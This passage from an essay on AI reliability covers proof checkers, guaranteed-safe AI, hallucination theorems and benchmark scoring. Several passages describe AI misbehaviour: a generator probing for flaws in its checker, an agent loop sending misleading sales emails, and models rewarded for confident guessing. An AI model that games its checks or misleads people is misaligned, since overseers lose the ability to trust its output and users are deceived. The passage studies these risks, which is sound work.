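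Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Labs, ran a program of this kind on endings with two bishops against a knight. Chess books had treated a certain defence by the knight as a draw since 1851. In 1983 Thompson's results showed that the bishops nearly always win, though they may need as many as 66 moves. A later table for seven pieces includes a position where forcing mate takes 549 moves, and no grandmaster can explain what most of those moves are for. The program plays these endings perfectly, which its designers could not do, even though it is deterministic and anybody can follow why it is correct.

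A defender of Premise 4 might reply that Thompson understood the procedure but not the moves, and that "fully understand" should cover both. Even this stronger condition doesn't limit a machine to its designers' abilities, because understanding a solution is usually easier than finding it. Most people who give up on a crossword clue see at once why the printed answer is right. Similarly, a machine could do things its designers would never have thought of but understand completely once they see them.

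In principle, a fully understood program could find a proof of any provable theorem. It would go through all possible texts in order of length, check each one mechanically, and stop at the first that proved the theorem. But with an alphabet of a hundred symbols, there are 10²⁰⁰⁰ texts of a thousand characters, and a program checking a trillion texts a second would get through only about 3 × 10¹⁹ in a year.

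In practice, then, full understanding limits speed and breadth. Fully understood programs do best where people can write down exact rules, as in chess endings or arithmetic. Nobody has written a program by hand that can converse, translate and write code as well as a trained language model. Premise 4 is false as it stands, but its defenders can fall back on the weaker claim that a machine with very wide abilities will, for the foreseeable future, contain parts that nobody understands. The question is then whether people can rely on the output of a machine they do not fully understand.

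### An unpredictable generator and a dependable checker

People can let a machine that nobody understands propose answers, and accept only those that pass a check by a simple machine they do understand. The best examples come from mathematics. In December 2026 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published a counterexample to the invariant subspace problem that one of its internal models had found.

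A linear operator is a rule that moves the points of a space while respecting addition and scaling. A subspace is a flat part of the space that passes through the origin, such as a line or a plane, and it is invariant if the operator moves none of its points out of it. If you turn a globe, for example, the line through the poles is invariant and so is the plane of the equator. In a complex space with a finite number of dimensions, at least two, every operator leaves some line invariant. The problem asks whether something similar is true in a Hilbert space with infinitely many dimensions, such as ℓ², whose points are endless lists of complex numbers whose squared sizes add up to a finite total. Must every operator that stretches distances by no more than some fixed factor have a closed invariant subspace, other than the origin alone and the whole space? ("Closed" means that the subspace contains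 the limits of its own sequences of points.)

Human experts had already made mistakes on this problem. *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), a post on the Spanish mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced a proof in January 2013 that the answer was yes. Within days, mathematicians found a gap in the proof, and Gallardo and Cowen withdrew it when they could not close the gap. Per Enflo, who had helped to show in the 1980s that the answer is no for a wider class of spaces, posted another argument for "yes" in 2023.

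The answer is no. Claude's paper constructs, in five pages, an operator on ℓ² that has no nontrivial closed invariant subspace. The operator is the limit of a sequence of operators that extend simpler ones on larger and larger finite-dimensional spaces, and the proof shows that assuming such a subspace exists leads to a contradiction. On 5 November, while working on the problem, Claude read a construction that OpenAI had published in October as part of a result on a more modest question. That construction kept its blocks separate, whereas Claude linked copies of the same block by small perturbations. Claude had the proof by 14 November. Anthropic's researchers then read and confirmed the argument and worked with Claude on the presentation.

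No designer could have foreseen that idea, and nobody needs to know how the model came to it to check the proof. The release included a version of the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematics. Lean's core, the kernel, accepts a theorem only if every step follows from earlier steps or from the axioms. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) rebuilt the proof separately and ran it through three different checkers, all of which accepted it. The audit also altered the material to test whether the checks would catch errors. When it left out one of the axioms on which the proof depends, the checker rejected the proof. The proof also failed when the audit removed the word "closed" from the statement, which makes the statement false because every operator on ℓ² has invariant subspaces that are not closed.

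How much a checker helps depends on how often it accepts something wrong. Suppose that a fraction p of the generator's answers are right, and that the checker passes every right answer and a fraction ε of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are wrong is then

(1 − p)ε ÷ (p + (1 − p)ε).

If only one answer in a thousand is right and the checker passes one wrong answer in a million, about one accepted answer in a thousand is wrong. If the checker passes one wrong answer in a hundred, 91% of accepted answers are wrong. A good checker can therefore make a very poor generator useful, though getting an answer may take many attempts. These figures assume that the generator isn't exploiting flaws in the checker. A capable generator with an incentive to get its answers accepted may search for such flaws, so an error rate measured on ordinary mistakes may be far too low. Lean's kernel,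 which checks proofs, had such a flaw in 2026, which is one reason to use several independent checkers.

Like the casino, the pair is a counterexample to Premise 2 if that premise requires designers to foresee each action. It also behaves like Turing's infallible machine, since it gives either a correct answer or none. But it answered a question that mathematicians had been unable to answer for decades, so a machine that sometimes gives no answer can still be very intelligent.

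People don't even have to understand the proof afterwards. They can in the case of the invariant subspace problem, and the mathematician Cătălin Badea published a step-by-step explanation the same month. But mathematicians don't yet know why the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture closely connected with the distribution of prime numbers, is true, even though it has been proved. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released the proof in November 2026 after working on it with Claude. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, and that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version had passed 250,000 pages when he gave up on it as unreadable.

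### The checker needs a precise question

Lean guarantees that the formal statement follows from the axioms, but somebody still has to make sure that the statement is the one people care about. According to Anthropic's files, no machine checks whether the Lean version of the counterexample matches the paper, and the two have small differences, such as a factor of two in one estimate. Go Check Yourself therefore expanded every definition in the formal statement and confirmed that it describes the Hilbert-space problem.

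Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, shows how easily a statement can go wrong. One line of Lean appears to express Fermat's last theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the line is false. That mistake would soon come to light, because nobody could prove it. A mistake that makes a statement too easy is more dangerous. Of about 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, some 38 had code that did not even state the paper's main theorem. (OpenAI had not said that it did.)

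Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, made such a mistake on purpose. He wrote a statement that looks like Goldbach's conjecture that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. But he replaced the exact equation with Lean's subtraction on natural numbers, which stops at zero, so 6 − 20 gives 0. As a result, the primes 3 and 3 counted as a solution for every even number from 6 upwards. All six kernel checks accepted the proof. He then tested 999,998 even numbers by exact arithmetic and found that the solution was correct only for 6.

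A related complaint is that the formal proof may differ from the one in the paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that this happened with OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up. They also prove that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem. This matters to a reader who wants to trust the prose. But a faithful formal statement and an accepted formal proof are enough to establish that the theorem is true, even if the paper's argument is different or bad.

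It helps if someone other than the generator writes the statement, preferably in advance. Google DeepMind's *Invariant Subspace Problem*, a page in a public collection of open problems in Lean, provides such a statement, including the condition that the space must have at least two dimensions. Some statements are much longer. Buzzard notes that the definitions behind one recent formal theorem, the classification of finite simple groups, take up about 5,600 lines, and that he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

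Mathematicians agree on what a mathematical question means, but nobody has a comparable definition of a fair sentence for a burglar or a good bedtime story. For such tasks, a person or another trained model has to check the machine's answers, and the machine and checker together are only as dependable as the checker.

### Proofs of safety and an AI without goals

Several researchers want to extend the method from theorems to machines that act in the world. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro call this the only path to controllable general AI. They would let a neural network learn a task, then use AI tools to extract the algorithm it had learnt and rewrite it as ordinary code. An AI would also write a proof that the code meets requirements people have chosen. Finding the proof may take great intelligence, but a short program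 can check it, and the hardware would run only code that came with a proof. Their main argument is that even a superintelligence cannot do what is mathematically impossible.

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including Tegmark, Omohundro and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, developed this into a general framework with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof need not establish absolute safety and could show, for instance, that the probability of an unacceptable effect is below one in a million.

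The words "according to the world model" are important. The actual probability of harm can be as high as

P(harm if the model is right) + P(the model is wrong in a way that matters).

If the proof puts the first term at one in a million, but engineers are only 99% sure of the model, they can't be more than about 99% sure that the system is safe. A better proof would barely increase their confidence.

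Progress since 2024 has been mainly in producing proofs. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set up a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, under David Dalrymple, to develop the approach. The amount of work needed to write proofs used to be a strong objection to it. *CSLib* (2026), which describes a library of verified computer science in Lean, cites a software system that took more than 20 person-years and about 480,000 lines to verify. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude, working largely on its own, wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days and produced the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem. The two figures are not directly comparable, because verifying software is a different job from formalising a known proof. But if machines can write proofs this quickly, the main obstacles will probably be the world model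 and the specification rather than the proofs.

Bengio and colleagues (2025) take a different route in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks: Can Scientist AI Offer a Safer Path?* Their Scientist AI would be a tool in the sense of having no goals of its own. It would explain the world and answer questions about it, but would not act to bring anything about. One part would propose theories T to account for the data D, and another would answer a question x by averaging over the theories:

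P(answer | x, D) = sum over T of P(answer | x, T) × P(T | D).

Suppose two theories fit everything known about a new drug. One has a probability of 0.9 and implies that the drug never damages the liver, while the other has a probability of 0.1 and implies that it does so in half of all patients. A system that picked the likelier theory would call the drug safe, but one that averaged the theories' predictions, weighted by their probabilities, would estimate a 5% risk of liver damage for each patient. Bengio and colleagues propose using an averaging system for scientific research and as a guardrail for other AIs. The guardrail would estimate the probability that an AI's planned action will cause harm and block the action if the estimate is too high. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to build the system.

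Unlike Tegmark and Omohundro, Bengio and colleagues don't require people to understand the whole machine. They still need some assurance that training has produced an honest predictor rather than something with aims of its own, and the design alone doesn't prove that.

### Two objections

The first objection is that the world is much harder to specify than a theorem. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that a proof is about symbols, so it guarantees something about the physical world only as far as the symbols describe that world correctly. To prove that a DNA synthesiser will never make a dangerous virus, somebody would have to define "dangerous virus" as a property of DNA sequences, and biologists can't predict what a new sequence will do in a human body from the sequence alone. A proof also can't show that the machine in the laboratory matches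 the one it describes, so someone has to inspect the machine.

An incomplete specification becomes more dangerous as the generator becomes more capable, because the generator will be better at finding actions that meet the letter of the specification but not its intent. Wiener warned in 1960 that a machine that learns strategy from war games might win by the rules of the game and still sacrifice everything its country cares about, even the country's survival. Supporters of guaranteed safety can answer that they don't need to specify everything. Engineers can state precisely that a program must not read other programs' memory, or that a drone must not leave a marked area, and systems that meet these requirements are useful. This is a good answer for particular dangers, but it doesn't yet amount to a guarantee for a superintelligence acting freely in the world, where the dangers include ones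 that nobody has thought to exclude.

The second objection is economic. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which calculates and displays a route but leaves the driving to the user. The essayist Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that users gain by letting the software act without human approval, because a trading program that waits for approval will lose to one that doesn't. Branwen also argued that agents become more intelligent than tools, because they can choose which experiments to run and how to allocate their computing time.

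Turning a predictor into an agent takes very little work. A salesman could ask a Scientist AI which of a hundred emails is most likely to bring in an order, send that one, add the reply to the data and ask again. A short program could repeat these steps all day. Although the predictor has no goal, the combined system pursues sales, and it will send misleading emails if those work best. A guardrail could block them if the salesman keeps it switched on, but the design doesn't protect people from users who choose not to use it as intended.

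Even in the mathematical successes, the systems did more than answer a question. Claude read other researchers' work while it looked for the counterexample, and it worked on Fermat's last theorem for 11 days, largely on its own. Lean checked only the resulting proofs, not the model's other actions. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at the Fermat code, he first put it in a sandbox, an isolated part of his computer, because AI-generated code could in theory delete all his files.

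## Hallucination and error: must an intelligent system sometimes be wrong?

A proof checker can reject a wrong proof, but most questions have no such checker. Language models sometimes answer these questions with falsehoods, called hallucinations, which some researchers think are an unavoidable side effect of intelligence. If so, a superintelligence would hallucinate too, and its designers could not remove the hallucinations without removing the intelligence that produced them.

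In his 1948 report, Turing returned to the objection from mathematical logic and replied that freedom from mistakes "is not a requirement for intelligence". To show how cleverness can cause a mistake, he told a story about the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss as a schoolboy. A teacher asked for the sum 15 + 18 + 21 + … + 54, and Gauss immediately wrote down 483. Each number is 3 more than the one before, so he could pair the smallest with the largest, the second smallest with the second largest, and so on, to make seven pairs that each add up to 69.

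Turing then imagined a teacher who sets five sums of this kind, followed by 23 + 34 + 45 + … + 100 + 112 + 122 + … + 199. The numbers go up in steps of 11, except that the ninth is 112 instead of 111. Gauss might miss this, use his shortcut and write 1887. A duller pupil who adds the numbers one at a time would get the right answer, 1888.

The story shows that intelligence can lead to a mistake, but not that it has to. Gauss could have checked the steps between the numbers before using the shortcut. This would have taken sixteen subtractions, about as much work as the sixteen additions he wanted to avoid. That is a good reason for a schoolboy to skip the check, but not for a computer that does billions of subtractions a second.

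Gauss's mistake also differs from most hallucinations. He had a method that works for every sum of a certain kind, and it brought him within 1 of the right answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. Kalai was born in the autumn, and no method that works for other people's birthdays leads to any of those dates.

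They also asked the model how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". It answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, though there is only one. Language models read tokens instead of letters, and might receive this word as D, EEP, SEE and K. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons step by step, spelled the word out and counted correctly. A better method can fix this kind of mistake because the question contains all the information needed to answer it. But a machine can't work out a birthday it has never come across, however intelligent it is, because the date can't be deduced from other facts.

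### Why a good predictor invents facts

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved a theorem about arbitrary facts. Their example is the claim that a woman had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. They call any such plausible claim a factoid and a false factoid a hallucination. A model's hallucination rate is the probability that a text it generates contains a hallucination.

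The theorem applies to models that are calibrated in a special sense. For every probability, the factoids that a model generates with that probability must have the same average probability of appearing in real text. For example, all the factoids that the model generates with a probability of one in a million each must have an average probability of one in a million of appearing in real text.

The proof uses an estimate that Turing devised and the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose the training data contain 1,000 reports of people's lunches, and 300 of these lunches appear only once. If you take out one report at random, there is a 30% chance that the remaining reports don't mention that lunch. The next report from the same source therefore has about a 30% chance of describing a lunch not in the data.

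A calibrated model must give about 30% of its probability to lunches it has never read about. But it can't tell which of these took place, and there are far more possible lunches than real ones. Nearly all of the 30% therefore goes to lunches that nobody ate. Kalai and Vempala's simplest bound, which holds for at least 99% of training sets, is

hallucination rate ≥ M − C − 300 × (facts ÷ possible hallucinations) − 7/√n.

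M is the share of factoids that appear exactly once in the training data, C measures how far the model is from being calibrated, and n is the number of training documents. If the training data contains one million lunch reports, half of which appear only once, and there are a billion false lunches for every true one, a perfectly calibrated model will invent lunches at least 49% of the time.

Kalai and Vempala assume that the training data contain no errors and that the world never changes, which makes the result more striking because the model hallucinates even under ideal conditions. The proof also depends on the facts being arbitrary. In the simplest version, all unseen factoids are equally likely given the training data. If many people ate the same lunch every day, a model could learn the pattern and hallucinate less. A version with weaker assumptions has an error term that grows with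 the training set, and *Innovation* (2026) points out that this bound guarantees nothing once the training set is large enough.

Despite the title of their paper, Kalai and Vempala write that nobody should take the result to mean that hallucination is inevitable. A model can avoid hallucinating if it is badly calibrated, which raises the term C. In the example with 1,000 reports, a model that only repeated lunches from its training data would never invent one, but it would give all its probability to lunches that account for only 70% of future reports. C would then be at least 0.3, which cancels M. Post-training has a similar effect. OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice test after pre-training, and less so after the reinforcement learning that helped to reduce its hallucinations.

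The theorem is about systems that produce claims as often as the claims occur in real text. It does not cover calibration in the ordinary sense, like a weather forecaster's, which is what a user wants from a calibrated adviser. A model that gives a probability of 1 in 365 that Kalai's birthday is 7 March is calibrated in this ordinary sense without making a false claim. Kalai and Vempala expect that even an ideal superintelligence would hallucinate if its goal were to predict text, but its designers could give it a different goal.

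Kalai and Vempala also found no statistical reason for a model to make mistakes about arithmetic, which follows rules, or about the titles of books and articles, which usually appear many times in the training data. Yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations. In 2023, a US court fined lawyers $5,000 after they submitted legal research that cited cases a chatbot had made up. Kalai and Vempala suggest that such errors may occur because a model has too little capacity to store all its training data, in which case a better model could avoid them.

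### Wrong on infinitely many questions

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, make the much stronger claim that no design, training method or data can eliminate hallucination. They treat a language model as a computable function from questions to answers, and the truth as another computable function, f, which gives exactly one correct answer f(s) to each question s. A model hallucinates with respect to f if it still gets at least one question wrong however many examples of f it has trained on.

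The proof is a diagonal argument, like the one for the halting problem:

1. List the models as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, counting each model at each stage of its training as a separate entry.
2. List all possible questions as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on.
3. Choose f so that the correct answer to s₀ is different from h₀'s answer, the correct answer to s₁ is different from h₁'s answer, and so on down the list.
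4. Every model on the list is now wrong about at least one question.

To produce infinitely many errors, Xu and colleagues choose a correct answer to each question that none of the models up to that point in the list gives. Model h₅ is then wrong about s₅, s₆ and every later question.

In a world like this, the truth depends on what the models answer, whereas real facts, such as Paris being the capital of France, do not. Xu and colleagues argue that their result carries over to the real world because their formal world is part of it, but this does not follow. They have proved that for every model there is some possible truth it would get wrong, but not that the actual truth about birthdays or chemistry is one of these.

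The theorem also assumes that a model learns about f only from examples of questions and answers. Xu and colleagues accept that the theorem doesn't apply to a model that can consult a database or use other outside knowledge, and that a model which never answers never hallucinates. Once a model answers a question that was not in its training data, there is a possible truth that would make the answer wrong, just as there is for people who expect the sun to rise tomorrow because it always has.

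Xu and colleagues also point out that the time all current models take to compute an answer grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, and that some tasks take longer than that. For example, a list of every 100-letter string that uses only A and B would have more than 10³⁰ entries. Neither a model nor a person could write it all out, but a model asked for the list could truthfully reply that it is too long to write.

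Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, prove a slightly stronger form of the theorem and then argue that it has no practical importance. Infinitely many questions can together have a tiny probability of being asked. Suppose people ask one question half the time, a second a quarter of the time, a third an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that answers the first twenty correctly and all the others wrongly is wrong on infinitely many questions, but its users will see an error only about once in a million questions.

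Suzuki and colleagues prove that, with enough correct training data, a suitable training method can make the probability of hallucination as small as desired, whatever the truth is and whatever people tend to ask. The method in their proof, a "Rote Memorizer", stores the questions and answers it has seen and returns a blank for any other question. With enough data, it has already seen nearly every question that people ask.

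Suzuki and colleagues do not recommend this method, because it would need an impractical amount of data. There are about 4 × 10²⁸ twenty-character strings of letters and spaces, and real questions are often longer. They also show that without assumptions about how language works, no method could do much better in the worst case. Kalai and Vempala point out that in many kinds of data, a constant fraction of items appears only once even as the dataset grows, so new questions may keep appearing for a very long time.

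The memoriser is not intelligent, and the proof assumes that future questions come from the same source as the training questions. People would want a superintelligence to answer questions nobody has answered before. The proof is still a good reply to Xu and colleagues. The diagonal argument is compatible with an error rate as close to zero as you like, so if a chatbot often invents facts, the cause must lie in its data or its algorithm.

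### Generating a truth and recognising one

Kalai and colleagues looked for the causes of hallucination in ordinary training. Their main idea is that a model can't reliably generate true statements if it can't tell true statements from false ones. They imagine a test called "Is-It-Valid", in which half of the statements are valid ones drawn from the same source as the training data and half are errors chosen at random. Any language model can take this test. If there are E possible errors, the model accepts a statement when its probability of generating that statement is more than 1/E, and otherwise rejects it. They prove that

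error rate in generating ≥ 2 × (error rate in judging) − V/E − δ.

V is the number of valid statements. δ is the gap between the total probability the model assigns to the statements it accepts and the share of real text that those statements make up.

The proof adds up the judge's two kinds of mistake. Suppose the judge accepts a fraction a of the E possible errors. The model generates each of these with a probability above 1/E, so it generates them with a total probability of at least a. Suppose the judge also rejects valid statements that make up a fraction b of real text. The model must then give the rejected statements a total probability of at least b − δ. Valid statements account for at most V/E of this, because there are at most V of them and each rejected one has a probability of at most 1/E. The rest goes to errors that the judge rejects. The model therefore generates errors with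 a total probability of at least a + b − V/E − δ. Since each half of the test consists of one kind of statement, the judge's error rate is (a + b)/2, which explains the factor of 2.

Suppose a model misjudges 10% of the statements in a test of telling true statements from false ones. If false statements greatly outnumber true ones and δ is small, the model will generate errors at least 20% of the time. Here δ is the difference between the share of real text made up of statements the model accepts as true and the total probability the model gives those statements. Pre-training tends to make δ small. For example, if the accepted statements made up 40% of real text but had only 30% of the model's probability, raising their probabilities would reduce the training penalty.

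For arbitrary facts, the result again depends on the share of facts that appear only once in the training data. If 20% of the birthdays appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. With 364 wrong dates for each person and 100 million training examples, the exact formula gives a minimum of 18%, before subtracting δ. Large models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, because many texts mention it. Unlike the 2023 theorem, this one covers answers to questions, and training data in which the answer is sometimes "I don't know".

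Other errors occur because a model is badly suited to its task. In the 1980s and 1990s, many language models predicted each word from only the two words before it. Such a model can't reliably choose between "her mind" and "his mind" to complete "She lost it and was completely out of", because its only input is "out of". If half of the sentences begin with "She" and half with "He", it will be wrong at least half the time. A modern model doesn't have this limitation because its input includes the whole sentence.

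Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Anyone could build a system that never hallucinates by having it look up a fixed set of questions in a database, do sums on a calculator, and otherwise answer "I don't know". But that system wouldn't be intelligent, so it doesn't show that an intelligent system can avoid error. A better counterexample is the language model paired with a proof checker that settled the invariant subspace problem.

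### Grading that rewards guessing

Post-training could teach a model to abstain when it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers use to compare models discourage this. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave "I don't know" no credit, the same as a wrong answer, and the tenth gave it partial credit at most. Students learn to guess on exams marked this way because a blank never earns anything.

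Suppose two models can each reliably answer 70 out of 100 questions, and have a 20% chance of guessing the answer to each of the others. The model that responds "I don't know" to the other 30 scores 70. The model that always guesses ranks higher because it scores 76 on average, even though it also gives an average of 24 false answers.

Kalai and colleagues want the instructions for each question to include a confidence target, t. A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). A model that has a probability p of being right can expect to score

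p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

Multiplying this by 1 − t, which is positive, gives p − t. Answering therefore raises the expected score only if the model's confidence is above the target. With a target of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (Kalai and colleagues give 2, which is the penalty for a target of two-thirds.) A model with 80% confidence should answer, because its expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. At 60% confidence it should abstain, because answering would lose 0.6 points on average. In the example with 100 questions, the honest model still scores 70 under this rule, while the guesser's average falls from 76 to 4.

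Some contests already work like this. In the software competition on the halting problem, answering that a program always stops raises a model's expected score only if that answer is more than 94% likely to be correct.

Kalai and colleagues want to change how the main benchmarks are scored, because adding another hallucination test would do little while every other test still rewarded guessing. They add that letting models search the web doesn't remove the incentive, since guessing still scores better than admitting uncertainty whenever the search finds nothing. They offer a proof and a survey of benchmarks, but did not retrain a model under the new scoring rules, so they have shown that the incentive exists but not what share of hallucinations it causes.

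### How often the leading models guess

One test that does penalise guessing is AA-Omniscience, from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Jackson, Keating and colleagues introduced it in *AA-Omniscience* (2025), with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. The company's launch announcement, also titled *AA-Omniscience* (2025), reported that all but three of the models were more likely to give a false answer than a correct one. In October 2026 the company removed questions that had become too easy. The new version has 3,000 questions, which models must answer in their own words and without tools (Artificial Analysis, *Intelligence Benchmarking*).

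Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports three main numbers for each model. Accuracy is the percentage of all questions that it answers correctly. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so a wrong answer costs 1 point and answering pays at any confidence above 50%. The hallucination rate is

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

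This rate is how often a model gave a wrong answer, instead of holding back, on the questions it failed to answer correctly. Artificial Analysis published the rate for three leading models in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026), and for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026).

| Model | Developer | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
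|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 59% | At least 12 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 50% | At least 10 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 11% | At most 11 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4% | At most 4 |

The last column follows from the rates and the best accuracy of any model on the test, which was 79%. GPT-6.2 Astra must therefore have failed to answer at least 21 questions in 100 correctly, and it gave wrong answers to 59% of those. Gemini 4 Argon can't have given more than four wrong answers in 100, even if it answered no questions correctly.

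The hallucination rate is misleading without the accuracy. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 10 wrongly, and abstains on 30. Its hallucination rate is 10 ÷ 40, or 25%. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it abstained on, the rate rises to 10 ÷ 20, or 50%, though it gives no more wrong answers. A model can also have a low rate because it rarely answers. The third-lowest rate on the test, 8%, belonged to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in another tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B.

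The model with 79% accuracy was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. It also had the highest net score, 67, so about 12% of its answers were wrong. That means it guessed on roughly 57% of the questions it missed, a hallucination rate nearly as high as GPT-6.2 Astra's. It still came first because it answered so many questions correctly and the penalty for wrong answers was low.

With a higher penalty for wrong answers, Claude Fable 5.2 could lose to a model that knows much less. An imaginary model with a hallucination rate of 4% would need an accuracy of 79% to match it if there were no penalty, 68% if each wrong answer lost 1 point, and only 49% if each lost 3 points. With a penalty of 9 points, which corresponds to a confidence target of 90%, an accuracy of about 5% would be enough, and a model that never answered would score higher than either. This comparison is a little unfair to Claude Fable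 5.2, which might have abstained more often if its instructions had mentioned such a penalty.

These results count against the idea that an intelligent model must make things up. All four models in the table are among the most capable in the world, yet one is about fifteen times as likely as another to give a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one. When Gemini 4 Carbon came out, it ranked first on the company's overall index of model ability, with a hallucination rate of 11%. The hallucination rate makes up only 5% of that index, so the difference between Gemini 4 Carbon's rate and Claude Opus 5.5's accounted for about two points.

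The rate can also change quickly. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that it fell by 38 percentage points from Gemini 3 Pro to the next version, Gemini 3.1 Pro. It also varies with the effort setting the user chooses: Gemini 4 Carbon had a rate of 11% at high effort and 4% at medium. Developers therefore seem to have considerable control over how often their models guess. But none of the leading models had a rate of zero, and the rate alone doesn't show how many right answers a cautious model held back.

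### The cost of not answering

A system that knows only some of the answers must sometimes be wrong or sometimes abstain. None of the theorems implies that it must be wrong, because it can always make fewer false statements by answering fewer questions. The drawback is that some of the answers it withholds would have been right.

Suppose a model faces 100 questions and correctly judges its chance of answering each one right. That chance is 95% for 60 of the questions, 70% for another 20, and 20% for the last 20.

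| The model answers | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every question | 75 | 25 | 0 |
| Only if more than 50% sure | 71 | 9 | 20 |
| Only if more than 90% sure | 57 | 3 | 40 |

Refusing the 20 hardest questions avoids 16 wrong answers and loses only 4 right ones. Refusing the next 20 avoids 6 more wrong answers but loses 14 right ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what happens when the model abstains. Someone who wants to know a singer's birthday can look it up, but a doctor with an unconscious patient has to act, and would rather have a diagnosis that is 70% likely to be right than none.

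The model can often do better than guess or stay silent. It can give the doctor the diagnosis along with its probability. It can also answer less precisely. Kalai and colleagues give the example of "Sometime in autumn" instead of "September 30". A vague but true answer may be all the user needs.

All of this depends on the model being able to detect its own uncertainty. Kalai and Vempala cite several studies in which researchers could often detect a hallucination from the model's probabilities or internal activity, or by asking it further questions. That is encouraging for invented birthdays, where the model has no basis for an answer. But Gauss was sure of 1887, so he would have given that answer with a confidence target of 75%, and probably with one of 99%. To catch his mistake, he would have had to check the steps between the numbers or add them up one by one.

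## Does reliability improve as AI becomes more capable?

A mistake early in a long task can spoil everything after it. This matters most for AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps. If each step independently succeeds with probability p, and one failed step ruins the task, an agent completes an n-step task with probability pⁿ. An agent that succeeds at 99% of steps completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time, while one that succeeds at 99.9% of steps completes it about 90% of the time.

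Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has made the same point about longer tasks. According to Fortune (2025), he compared a 1% error rate over 5,000 steps to compound interest, and said that whether the final answer was right would be a matter of chance. The formula gives a far lower probability of success, below one in a billion trillion. To have an even chance of completing 5,000 steps without error, an agent could make only about one mistake every 7,200 steps.

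The formula assumes that nobody corrects mistakes. If the agent corrects nine out of ten of its mistakes, its effective error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, and its success rate on 100-step tasks rises from 37% to 90%. The formula also assumes that mistakes are independent. But an agent that gets 99% of steps right might fail every time on one kind of step, such as reading American dates, and never on any other. It would complete every task that doesn't involve American dates, and its users could learn to enter those dates themselves.

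Premise 2, that designers cannot rely on what they cannot foresee, is false for a casino because the owners know the odds. It is false for AI only if designers can know how often their systems succeed, and if that rate is high enough and holds when the task changes slightly. Researchers have begun to measure both the success rate and how well it holds under such changes.

### Two years of AI agents

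Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, took four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and devised twelve metrics for them:

- **Consistency** (four metrics) is whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task, by similar actions and at a similar cost.
- **Robustness** (three) is whether it still succeeds when a tool fails, a data format changes or somebody rewords the instructions.
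- **Predictability** (three) is whether its stated confidence matches how often it succeeds, and is higher on the tasks it gets right. This is narrower than the usual meaning, because it covers only the agent's forecasts of its own success.
- **Safety** (two) is how often the agent breaks a rule, such as a ban on unauthorised changes to a booking, and how much harm this could do.

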